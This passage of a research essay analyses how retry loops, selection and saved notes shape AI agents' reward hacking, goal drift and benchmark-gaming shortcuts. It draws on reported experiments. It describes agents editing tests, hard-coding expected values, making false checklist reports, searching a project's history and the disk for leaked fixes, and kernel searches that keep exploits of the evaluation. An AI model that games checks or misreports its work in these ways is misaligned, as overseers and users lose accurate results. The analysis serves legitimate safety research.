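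An agent can fail at several honest attempts and then cheat without having become more likely to cheat over the run. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of containing a hack, a run of ten attempts includes at least one hack about 18% of the time ($1-0.98^{10}$). In nearly half of the runs that contain a hack, the first one comes at the sixth attempt or later.

A second possibility is that the agent learned something from the feedback. An error message may show the exact value that a test expects, and the agent can then write code that returns it. A third is that the agent's own earlier hacks, still in the transcript, made it more willing to cheat again. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

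| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More draws | Make the same number of attempts, each with an empty transcript and fresh files | The fresh attempts contain at least one hack as often as the loop does |
| Information from feedback | Give a fresh agent the facts from the feedback, but none of the failed attempts | It hacks on its first attempt as often as the original agent did late in the loop |
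| Changed tendency after its own hacks | Keep the facts the same, but replace the earlier hack with an honest attempt | The agent hacks less often |

Isolating the effect of repeated failure requires a further control. An experiment could keep the error messages the same and change only the stated number of failures, as in the test on Qwen, and measure how often the agent cheats.

Another useful measure is how the chance of a first hack changes from one attempt to the next. It stays constant if the attempts are independent draws, and it should jump after a particular error message if the information in that message matters. But pooling different tasks can hide a rise, because the tasks most likely to be hacked produce their first hacks early and drop out of the count.

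*Hack-Verifiable Environments* includes an experiment relevant to the third explanation. Three models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games, in which they had to guess a hidden word. The experiment used no selection, but the models had a lasting record of all the earlier games in a series. A file elsewhere on the system contained the answer. The models often played several games before first opening the file, but once they had, they almost always opened it again.

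The authors call hacking "addictive" on this evidence, but the high rate of repetition does not show that one hack made the next more likely. Runs would differ in how prone they were to hacking even if earlier hacks had no effect. Suppose that agents open the file in 80% of games in half of the runs and never open it in the other half. The overall rate is then 40%, but the rate after an earlier hack is 80%. An agent that had opened the file once also knew where to find the answers, which could itself make another hack more likely. A better test would tell every agent where the file is, and then compare agents that remember opening it with agents that remember winning honestly.

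Vaid comes closer to such a test by planting the earlier hack. In one experiment, agents saw a working cheat for the current problem, labelled as accepted. When the record presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, and when it presented it as a teammate's, all 84 did. In an earlier experiment, 7% of agents working alone had cheated. Seeing a cheat had a large effect, but presenting it as the agent's own didn't make agents any more likely to repeat it. The planted code also showed agents how to pass the test, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that information from any change in their tendency to cheat.

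A new problem better separates a tendency to cheat from information retained from the first problem, because the old code no longer works. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty team record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record on the first. This suggests that the tendency to cheat carried over, but the agents had also learned that the system accepts code written around a test.

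When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. This result comes closest to testing whether hiding earlier attempts reduces cheating. It suggests that most of the effect depended on the full conversation, but the change of agent also replaced legitimate information with a summary. No published experiment seems to hide only the earlier attempts from a retrying coding agent and measure how often it cheats afterwards.

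Rejecting a hack may not prevent further cheating if the hack stays in view. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. A retry loop could have the same problem, since a failed hack stays in the transcript and the agent may improve it. The outcome also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat.

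### Strategy or a better-aimed exploit

Most of these hacks are single exploits that the agent finds or improves using feedback. In the essay loop, the judge scored every revision immediately, and no revision had to prepare for a later one. So the experiment could not have shown a coherent strategy even if the essay-writing model had been capable of one.

The false checklist comes a little closer to a coherent strategy. In a transcript that McKee-Reid and colleagues print, a model first reports honestly that the checklist is incomplete. After this earns a low reward, the model plans a deceptive answer in its reflection and then gives that answer. The plan is useful only because there is a next attempt. But the deception consists of one false report, and the loop ends as soon as it works. The researchers had already fine-tuned this model on milder forms of cheating, so the example is not evidence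 that the record alone produced the plan.

Some of the ImpossibleBench cheats look elaborate. In one, o3 had to make two objects count as unequal at first and equal later. It wrote code that set a hidden marker when a program checked which object came first, and the marker changed the result of later equality checks. The code's steps depend on one another, but the agent could have written them all in a single edit, so the exploit's complexity is little evidence that the agent followed a strategy across the run.

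Zhong and colleagues also undid any changes to the test files before scoring, which blocked one way to cheat. Cheating fell most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing the tests, although other methods remained open. If those models' cheating had been aimed at passing by any means, more of them might have switched to writing code tailored to the tests. But the researchers compared separate sets of runs and did not follow an agent before and after the block.

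The clearest case of an agent trying other routes comes from an experiment with no judge and no retry loop. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current coding models 20 difficult problems from large open-source projects, after removing the published fixes from the project history and cutting off the network. Nearly every model looked for a fix anyway. Typically the agent first worked on the problem honestly, and when it got stuck, it searched the project's later history, then the version-control system's internal storage, and finally the rest of the computer.

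This passes the second test of a coherent strategy, because the agent kept looking for the answer after several routes had failed. It passes the first test only in part. Listing old versions of a project is useful only if the agent then reads the right one, so the value of the first step depends on the second. But the separate searches are alternatives, and a failed search of the history doesn't help with a search of the disk.

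Gui argues that the models learned this routine in training environments where the answers had leaked. Different models used similar sequences of commands, which fits that explanation but does not prove it. The runs kept a lasting record that showed the agent its earlier searches had failed, and no selector chose among candidate actions. So at least this kind of persistence can appear without per-step selection. If Gui is right about its origin, most of the search plan was already in the model's weights when the run began.

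## Trading agents that take over another agent's transcript

The trading agents in this section have a lasting record but no selector. At each step the model makes a single decision, with no alternatives to choose from, and a program carries it out. We can therefore see what a record can do without a selector.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model manages the portfolio of a simulated hedge fund called Apex Capital. Each step is one quarter. The model receives money to invest, a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and tools for buying, selling and looking up each company's carbon emissions. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the transcript, sets a goal of either maximising profit or minimising emissions. These goals conflict because the fastest-growing stocks also pollute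 the most.

An agent with the emissions goal faces pressure to act against it. The agent reads about rivals that dropped their environmental rules and prospered, and gets emails from pension funds complaining about returns. None of these messages includes an instruction to change the goal. If the agent starts buying stocks that conflict with the goal anyway, it sees news articles that praise the fund's new direction.

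To measure drift, the researchers compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. If $\phi_e$ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal, and $\phi_b$ is the same share in the baseline run, then

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e).$$

A separate score for inaction counts old holdings that the agent should have sold but kept. Both run from 0 to 1.

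Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, the action scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. An instruction to completely ignore emissions lowered the scores sharply. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters and then switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted in this version, but the other models did even with an emphatic prompt, and they drifted more after a longer first phase.

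### Is the agent imitating its own transcript?

A longer first phase puts more text between the goal and the current decision. It also leaves more old stocks to sell and adds more examples of the agent pursuing profit to the transcript. Arike and colleagues tested these possible causes separately.

They first replaced the whole first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the goal was not the main cause. Next, they deleted the transcript but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. The scores then did not rise significantly with the length of the first phase, so the old holdings alone could not explain the trend. Finally, they kept the incoming messages but replaced all the agent's replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these random replies.

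Arike and colleagues conclude that drift comes mainly from pattern-matching, meaning that the model continues the kind of behaviour it sees in its transcript. They call the random-string evidence only "suggestive", because most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant. That test's scoring is also a problem, because an agent that imitates random strings makes no trades, which counts as maximum drift even though the agent isn't pursuing the other goal. The deleted transcript is better evidence, although the researchers applied no pressure in that test.

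If its goal never changes, an agent can also stick to it by imitating what it did in the first few quarters. A long, steady run is therefore weak evidence that the agent would keep to its goal if it were given a different history.

### Newer models, with and without an inherited transcript

Menon and colleagues gave newer models a different history. They used GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one standard and one that reasons before acting. Most of the trading experiments used ten random seeds, which varied the available stocks and the pressure messages. The drift score now described the whole portfolio at time $t$:

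$$GD_t = 0.5-0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}}-B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right).$$

Here $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal and $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in stocks that don't. When the agent has invested everything, the score is the share of the portfolio in the wrong stocks.

Given a profit goal and pressure to cut emissions, all the newer models stayed at or close to zero drift for 30 quarters, but GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten quarters, with the same goal and kind of pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini generally moved even more of the portfolio into low-emission stocks. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently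 returned to that goal.

These models had resisted the pressure in their own runs, so the inherited history must have made the difference. But that history contained praise as well as bad trades, because the simulation praises an agent that drifts. After taking over, Qwen3-235B cited the fund's growing reputation for its community standards, so some of the effect may come from the praise.

All the models also continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the ten seeds can't show how much the result depends on that transcript. Menon and colleagues chose it because it showed drift. Arike and colleagues likewise resampled their first phases until at least 95% of the portfolio was in profit-seeking stocks. In both cases the researchers selected the starting transcript, although nothing selected the actions that followed. The experiments show how models act when they continue from such a transcript,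 but provide little evidence about how often one would arise.

### Switching goals, reversing them, and moving to a hospital

In the goal-switching experiments, the agent had to minimise emissions until the fund's total fell below a threshold, then immediately pursue profit. The researchers fixed the switch at 16 or 32 quarters, but the agent had to notice when the threshold was met. In the inherited version, GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and the first ten quarters of the second, then a newer model ran the next ten. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift after both the shorter and the longer history.

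In the goal-reversal experiment, the same model traded throughout. It pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude kept investing for profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new goal, and in one transcript it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell its polluting stocks.

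The earlier trades in this experiment were correct when the agent made them, so a transcript can cause drift even if it contains no mistakes. Qwen3-235B drifted towards low emissions when it inherited GPT-4o-mini's transcript, and towards profit after the reversal. A simple preference for green investments can't explain both. Preferences may still contribute, since *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies a model's values as one of three major factors in the drift of coding agents, along with pressure and accumulated context.

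Menon and colleagues repeated some of the tests in a simulated emergency room, using five seeds. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while news of deaths and threats of prosecution pushed it to treat the sickest first. They measured drift as the share of possible pairs of patients that the agent put in the wrong order.

| Experiment | Models that kept to the goal or returned to it | Models with the clearest drift |
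|---|---|---|
| Fund, own run under pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o-mini |
| Fund, inherited run under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B, Gemini (standard) |
| Fund, own run, switch after 16 quarters | The other newer models | Qwen3-235B, Claude (standard) |
| Fund, own run, switch after 32 quarters | Most other newer models, with low drift | Qwen3-235B, both Claude versions |
| Fund, inherited run, switch after 16 quarters | GPT-5.1, Gemini (reasoning) | Most of the others |
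| Fund, inherited run, switch after 32 quarters | GPT-5.1 | Most of the others |
| Fund, goal reversal | GPT and Gemini models, Claude (reasoning) | Qwen3-235B, Claude (standard) |
| Emergency room, own run under pressure | The other newer models | Gemini (standard), Claude (reasoning) |
| Emergency room, inherited run under pressure | All except Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B |
| Emergency room, inherited run with a goal switch | The other newer models | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

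Obedience to the system prompt did not predict these results well. When a user message contradicted the prompt, the two GPT-5 models followed the prompt every time, and Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often. Yet Qwen3-235B was among the models most influenced by an inherited transcript.

### New money and old holdings

Past choices can affect the agent's later decisions in two ways. The transcript gives the model examples to imitate, and stocks bought earlier stay in the portfolio until the agent sells them. After the 32-quarter history, most models recognised that the goal was now profit and invested each quarter's new money accordingly. But they kept the old low-emission stocks, although the prompt told them to move existing investments too. In one of its own runs, Qwen3-235B called two weak stocks "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because it had received no explicit order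 to sell.

A longer inherited history can raise the drift score even if the model behaves the same way. Suppose that every quarter brings the same budget and prices never change. A model that inherits 30 quarters of wrong investments, then buys only the right ones for ten quarters and sells nothing, still ends with a score of $30/40=0.75$. In the goal-switching experiments, the new model inherits either 26 or 42 quarters of low-emission investments, so the same behavior would leave scores of about 0.72 and 0.81. This effect may account for some of the extra drift that Menon and colleagues found after longer histories.

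But old holdings can't explain how Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini behaved after the first takeover. Their drift generally rose after they took over, so they were making new wrong trades.

It is less clear why so many models failed to sell. The wording of the prompt explains part of it for GPT-5-mini, which returned fully to the goal only when the prompt explicitly mentioned existing holdings. The models may also have been following the transcript's example of holding on to stocks. When Arike and colleagues deleted the transcript, extending the first phase no longer increased drift significantly, even though the agent still had more to sell. Neither group ran the reverse test, which would keep the transcript but replace the portfolio with one that already fits the goal.

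In the emergency room, patients leave the queue and the agent can reorder the rest at every step, so past choices are less likely to accumulate. This may be one reason models recovered better there. Menon and colleagues suggest others, including the simpler task, the different length of the runs and the models' values.

### Errors that persist and errors that lead to more errors

A record can preserve an old deviation and also make a new one more likely, as the carrier does in the ten-step model. Two simpler experiments separate these effects.

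*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* shows an error persisting after it was inserted into a model's transcript. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had to write down a counter that went up by one at every step. Around step 100, the experimenter added ten to the number in the transcript. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, adding one correctly each time. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct value within two steps.

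In the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used, past errors led to new ones. They checked whether each addition was correct given the previous total, so carrying a wrong total forward did not count as another error. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so length alone can't explain the new mistakes. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the problem, while asking it to recheck its answers gave mixed results.

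Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures in one, 33% in another and 48% in the third. These figures are rough because the researchers relied on written explanations of the failures and had no corrected histories for comparison.

The reasoning models that didn't show this effect apparently worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. A portfolio manager can't ignore earlier turns as easily, because it needs to know what it owns. That may be why reasoning gave only partial protection in the fund.

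### Stronger models and misleading records

No published study seems to have repeated the inherited-transcript experiment in the fund with the strongest models of 2026. The closest test on newer models concerns ordinary mistakes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue runs that other models had started. The task was to fill the slots of a plan, such as a week's meals, by looking up the right values. In each of 319 saved states, the earlier model had entered a wrong value. The researchers left that value in the plan and changed only the transcript, then measured how many of the next few unfinished or incorrect slots held the right value at the end.

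| Transcript given to the new model | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original | 50% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original plus a note that identifies the mistake and gives the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten to show that the earlier model entered the right value | 44% |

The rewritten transcript made the results worse even though it contained a correct example, which suggests that the new models were not simply copying what they saw. They may have treated the transcript as a list of finished work and so left the wrong value alone. This explanation is uncertain because the rewritten transcript and the helpful note also differ in other ways, such as who appears to be speaking.

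In a second experiment, an agent had just tried to change a database, and the researchers independently controlled whether the change was really there and whether the transcript reported success. When the change was missing, the task completion rate was 45% if the transcript correctly reported failure and 28% if it falsely reported success. When the change was present, the rate was 49% if the transcript correctly reported success and 38% if it falsely reported failure.

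This is compatible with the deletion test in the fund, where removing the transcript seemed to help, because an empty transcript contains no false claims and the trading agent could still look up its portfolio. The transcripts that Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote contained false reports that the work was done. To recover, an agent needs some way to find out about the old error, either from the record or from the environment.

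Human labels on 2,620 agent runs fit this account. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents often miss their own mistakes but recover because the environment gives them detailed feedback. Agents that operate a computer notice their errors but get no such feedback and stay stuck.

### Persistence without a plan

These experiments show that a deviation can last, and can make further deviations more likely, without any selector. They don't show a coherent strategy, because each purchase of low-emission stock lowers the portfolio's emissions immediately, whether or not the agent buys more later. The holdings build up, but a later purchase doesn't depend on earlier ones to have this effect.

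A single early mistake can also produce a long, consistent sequence. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse a wrong table or a mistaken diagnosis as if it were correct, so their final output is internally consistent but wrong. The miscounting model did the same on a smaller scale.

None of the experiments blocked a drifting agent to see whether it would find another route. The fund offered no investments in about one in five quarters, but this stopped the agent from buying for either goal. Menon and colleagues carried the previous score forward for those quarters.

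One transcript that Arike and colleagues print contains an accidental obstacle. An agent meant to minimise emissions put half of its planned purchases into two oil companies whose shares it already held. Neither stock was available that quarter, so both orders failed. The agent could have bought three other fast-growing, high-emission stocks, but it bought none of them and kept the cash. An agent determined to raise profits could easily have switched to those stocks, so this behaviour looks more like repeating familiar purchases. This is only one case, though, and the agent may have been trying to balance profits against emissions.

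A test could start with a model that has the profit goal but has inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift towards low emissions. The experimenter would remove all low-emission stocks from sale for several quarters. If the agent still kept emissions down, by holding cash or selling its worst polluters, it would be pursuing low emissions by another route. If it started buying the most profitable stocks instead, the drift had probably depended on having the familiar stocks to buy.

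## Searches and agents that save partial work and notes

In the cases so far, material from earlier steps lasted without anyone choosing to keep it. Other systems save material on purpose. A search program may store promising half-finished runs and continue each of them several times, which gives it both selection and a lasting record. An agent may write notes that it rereads later. The notes are also a lasting record, but they involve selection only to the extent that the agent or a score decides what goes into them.

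### Copying a half-finished run

Tree search saves the state of a run after each step, so that it can return to any saved state and try something else. In a common version, Monte Carlo tree search, each state $i$ has an average score $\bar q_i$ from the $n_i$ attempts that passed through it. Among the states that follow from one parent, the search picks the one with the highest value of

$$\bar q_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

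where $n$ is the parent's number of attempts and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours states it has rarely tried.

Suppose an agent is repairing a program and has two saved states. In state A it edited the code immediately, and six attempts from there averaged 0.6. In state B it first wrote a test, and two attempts from there averaged 0.4. With $c=1$, the selection values are 1.19 for A and 1.42 for B, so the search restores the files and transcript saved at B. The generator proposes a command, the environment runs it, and a scorer rates the result 0.7. The search saves the new state under B, raises B's average to 0.5, and starts the next round. Tree search can return to B later, whereas a per-step selector that chose A would have discarded B permanently. Tree search also scores commands after the environment has run them.

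Resampling keeps several runs going at once. Suppose eight runs have each taken three steps, and a scorer gives one of them 3 points and the others 1 point each. The program then draws eight runs from these, with repeats allowed and each run's chance proportional to its score. On average it draws the leading run 2.4 times and each of the others 0.8 times. Some of the others disappear, while the copies of the leader continue separately until the next scoring.

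Copying restores inheritance within a single search. Each copy starts with its parent's whole transcript and files, diverges through new random draws, and may later be copied itself. These systems therefore have a form of reproduction even though the model's weights stay fixed, so the dispute over whether selection can build anything without reproduction doesn't apply to them.

The ten-step model shows how much copying can contribute. Take eight runs with no carrier and a scorer that always recognises the run furthest along the plan. Every $m$ steps, the program replaces all eight runs with copies of the leader. The chance of completing the plan is

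$$\Big[1-\big(1-0.05^m\big)^8\Big]^{10/m}.$$

| Steps between copies | Chance of the whole plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | $3\times10^{-9}$ |
| 5 | $6\times10^{-12}$ |
| 10 (whole-run selection) | $8\times10^{-13}$ |

Copying after every step gives the same result as per-step selection among eight candidates. With longer gaps between copies, one run has to make several deviations in a row by luck.

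Longer gaps between comparisons help, however, when a step looks bad at first. Suppose a plan has two steps, and only the second has a visible benefit. A short-sighted per-step selector that rejects the first step whenever it has an alternative would let the pair through about once in 80 billion attempts. If eight runs each take two steps before the scorer compares them, the chance that at least one contains the pair is about 2%. The scorer can then detect the benefit and copy that run. Saving partial work can therefore get a plan past a step that per-step selection would block, if the benefit appears before the next comparison.

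### What a search can restore

Both methods need to restore an agent's environment to an earlier state. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent often works on its user's machine, which nobody can duplicate for each branch. Zainullina and colleagues found that saving and restoring state was unreliable even in isolated containers.

*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that removes part of this obstacle. It records every model call, command and file change in a branching history, and it can copy the agent together with its files and processes. Copying is fast because the copy shares existing files with the original and stores only later changes. In three Terminal-Bench environments of up to 5.8 gigabytes, it took 134 to 143 milliseconds, or about 2–3% of one agent turn, while a full copy of the largest environment took 53 seconds.

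Shepherd can undo file changes by itself, but it needs a user-written routine to undo database changes, and it can't undo an email or a model call. A search over actions like sending emails would carry out the actions on every branch it explored, including branches it later discarded. Tree search therefore suits a coding agent in a sealed environment much better than an agent that deals with customers.

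Fast copying would also help with the experiment proposed for the run that fetched a published answer, because an experimenter could continue a recorded run from any turn without replaying the earlier commands.

### Sakana's archive of fast programs

Searching for a better program avoids most of these difficulties, because a program is text and easy to copy. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The company claimed that the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than standard software.

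Outside analysts could not confirm the gains. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes Sakana's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana also acknowledged other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier run of the standard software.

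Sakana did not explain in its statement how the memory exploit arose. A model may have written it in a single proposal, or the search may have improved it over several rounds. The case shows that a search with an archive can produce an exploit, but not that the search built it up step by step.

The design would have let a successful exploit spread easily. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's later system. In each round, the program shows a model up to five correct kernels from the archive, ordered from slowest to fastest. It collects eight new proposals, asks language models to check them for errors, tests the four with the best ratings on a graphics processor, and saves the results. If a kernel wrongly passed the correctness test and appeared 50 times faster, later prompts would probably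 present it as the best example.

The later system's average speed-up on an existing set of 200 tasks fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times when Lange and colleagues excluded flawed tasks. They attribute the higher figure largely to loopholes, but the drop is a poor measure of cheating. They excluded more than 80 tasks, most of them because the reference program was inefficient. One kernel multiplied by a diagonal matrix 51 times faster than the reference, mainly because the reference did a lot of unnecessary arithmetic. In another task, the last operations always produced the same constant, so a kernel that hard-coded the constant appeared 124 times faster.

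Exploits in an archive can also cause trouble long after the search has ended. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) rescreened Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels for a comparison. For each of 59 problems, it started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and moved on to the next fastest if a kernel gamed the test or only called ready-made functions.

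*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a similar problem, a "cheating phenomenon", in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs, here to solve mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve exploited checks that tested a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, only at separate points. A function could therefore pass even if it dropped below zero between them.

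### A shortcut that stayed in the program

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) tracks the saved program from round to round, which shows much more clearly whether a search builds on a flaw. It covers 65 searches on 22 kernel-writing tasks, with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 as the generator.

Each search starts from a working kernel and lasts 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model sees the task description, the best kernel so far and feedback from testing, and writes one new kernel. If $\kappa_k$ is the new kernel and $\kappa^\star_{k-1}$ the saved one, the search applies the rule

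$$\kappa^\star_k=\begin{cases}\kappa_k & \text{if } S(\kappa_k)>S(\kappa^\star_{k-1}),\\ \kappa^\star_{k-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The score $S$ combines the kernel's speeds on a few measured settings, such as problem sizes, and is zero if any output is wrong. After the search, Gallego tested the final kernel on a setting not used in the scoring.

This is almost the cumulative selection that Dawkins described, except that the generator can use the task description to make informed changes.

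In 53 searches, the kernel became at least 5% faster on the measured settings. In 16 of these (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the new setting. Two of the 16 were harmless, because the kernel was already running close to the hardware's limit in the new setting. The other 14 include the following cases, with speeds relative to the starting kernel.

| Generator and task | Change in the final kernel | Measured settings | New setting |
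|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, cryptographic sum | Fast code for the one measured value of a parameter | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| GPT-5.5, Fourier transform | Fast code for particular sizes, slow code for others | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| Opus 4.7, binary multiplication | A routine that suits only the measured type of calculation | 2.10× | 0.34× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, table lookup | A wrong constant in code that the measured settings never run | 36.5× | Wrong output |

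In the cryptographic task, the parameter $d$ was 2 in every measured setting. In round 4, the model added a separate fast path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case", and the search kept the change. The final kernel was about eight times faster on the measured settings but 10% slower than the original when $d$ was 3.

Gallego also traced three searches round by round. The kernel's performance on the measured and new settings moved together until a shortcut entered the saved kernel. The measured score then kept rising, while on the new setting the kernel became slower than the original or gave wrong output. The searches therefore kept the flawed program and built on it. Some of the later gains may have come from ordinary tuning of the measured code, so the shortcut itself may not have become more elaborate.

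Gallego graded the failures with the help of a language model that had to cite specific code or measurements. A second model, which had not seen the grades, gave the same type of failure in 15 of 21 cases and the same judgment of whether the result was gamed or harmless in 18. Each search initially ran only once. When Gallego repeated the cryptographic search, it reached almost the same loss on the new setting through a different shortcut. A repeat of the binary multiplication search found no speed-up.

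### How much did selection contribute?

Gallego argues that selection pressure is enough to produce such shortcuts, even without intent. The binary multiplication case fits this view, because the model's reasoning over ten rounds never mentioned the type of calculation that later ran slowly. But in the cryptographic task, the model identified the measured value as the benchmark case, and GPT-5.5 similarly tailored one kernel to known benchmark sizes. In those searches, the generator targeted the test before the selection rule chose.

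The study has no comparison group in which the search kept new kernels at random or models wrote only one kernel. Either group would help show how many shortcuts selection added to those the models would have written anyway.

A mistake in three task descriptions allowed a better controlled comparison. The descriptions included the setting that Gallego had reserved for the final test, and four of the winning kernels contained code written for it. These kernels passed the test and count as successes in the 30% figure. Gallego then repeated the searches with and without the hint. Four combinations of model and task again produced kernels with code for the reserved setting when the hint was present, and none of the four did without it.

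Repeated selection also lets a search fit the particular settings in a test. Every decision to keep or discard a kernel reveals a little about them, and the program can retain what it reveals. Suppose the $N$ measured settings are a random sample, scores span a range $B$, and the search receives $k$ bits of feedback. Gallego proves that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the measured score exceeds the true average by at most

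$$r=B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With ten rounds of one-bit feedback, three settings and $\beta=0.05$, the margin is $r\approx1.33B$. This exceeds the whole range of scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the margin to $0.1B$ would take about 530 settings, or about 67,000 with the detailed timings that the real searches received. The formula gives an upper bound on inflation for any generator, and actual inflation can be far lower. The improvement carried over in 37 of the 53 successful searches.

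These shortcuts fail the first test of a coherent strategy because the rule keeps a kernel only if its score rises immediately. It would discard a preparatory change that slowed the program for one round. An archive can store such a change, and Sakana promoted its archive partly as a way to discover "stepping stone" kernels. But Sakana's later system shows the fastest kernels to models, so a slow preparatory version would still be at a disadvantage.

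The evidence on the second test comes from the cryptographic task, whose description forbade building configuration values into the compiled code. The winning kernel complied by reading $d$ at run time and branching on its value, with much the same result as the ban was meant to prevent. The ban was there from the start, so it did not block a route the search was already using, though the kernel looks like a way around an obstacle. The selection rule also rewards any route to a higher score and requires no commitment to a particular one.

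### Notes that an agent writes for itself

The transcript keeps each action and its output until the harness shortens the transcript, whereas a note contains only what the model wrote down. Writing a note is therefore a form of selection, although the model usually does it without comparing alternatives.

Compressing events into notes can change their meaning. Suppose a test fails because a server is still starting, then passes after the agent waits five seconds. The agent may write, "Always wait five seconds before testing." This note omits the reason for waiting and turns a single event into a general instruction. If the harness later removes the original test from the transcript, the agent will no longer have the evidence that would show when the instruction applies.

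A note can also preserve a deviation's influence on later steps after the deviation has left the transcript. In the ten-step model, per-step selection among eight candidates completed the plan 20% of the time when the first deviation made later ones more likely. Suppose the plan's steps are 30 turns apart and the harness keeps only the latest 20 turns, so each deviation has left the transcript before the next one is due. If only the transcript carried that influence, the chance of completing the plan falls back to $1.9\times10^{-5}$. If the agent writes a note with the same effect after the first deviation and rereads it, the chance returns to 20%. Even if the agent writes such a note in only one run out of ten, the overall chance is about 2%, roughly a thousand times higher than with no notes.

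In experiments from earlier sections, a wrong count persisted when a model wrote it down and reread it, but Pakhomov and colleagues found that a note pointing out an old mistake helped agents recover from it.

Notes may be worse at carrying a general tendency, since most of the effect of an accepted cheat disappeared when Vaid gave a fresh agent only the earlier agent's notes. The notes persisted in all three experiments, but no selector chose among different versions of them.

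### When a system saves the version that scores best

Wahi's comparison of weights, selection and persistent text helps to distinguish choosing an output from storing it. When a system only selects among outputs, nothing carries over to the next use except the scorer and the selection procedure. If it also saves the winning output as an instruction, example or memory, that text can influence everything the generator later produces with it in context.

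In Wahi's example, a stored prompt raised a judge's pass rate by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary, which shows that saved text can hold a shortcut. But the system reused that prompt across separate inputs, so the example is not evidence of a multi-step strategy within one agent run. Selection can also remove useful content from saved text. In another incident, incorrect labels led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules from a prompt.

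Selecting among eight candidates can make an action at most eight times as likely. A note has no comparable limit, because it changes the probabilities the generator draws from. If a model almost never takes an action on its own but reliably follows a written instruction to take it, a one-sentence note could make the action thousands of times more likely. Wahi points out that limiting a text's length does not usefully limit its effect, since one line may change behaviour greatly while a long addition may hardly matter.

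People can read a saved text, compare versions and restore an old one, which they can't easily do with a change in a model's weights. But they may still fail to foresee the text's effects. For example, a note about waiting five seconds looks harmless but could waste hours in a run with thousands of tests.

Some agents carry their memory from one task to another. *KernelBlaster* (Dong, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel-writing agent that draws on memory of earlier exploration, because agents without such a memory make poor use of what they have already tried. If the memory stored a shortcut like the special path for $d=2$, the agent might begin its next task with that approach. That would depend partly on how specific the note was. "Use a fast path when $d=2$" would be useless in most other tasks, while "write special code for the sizes in the test" could apply to many of them.

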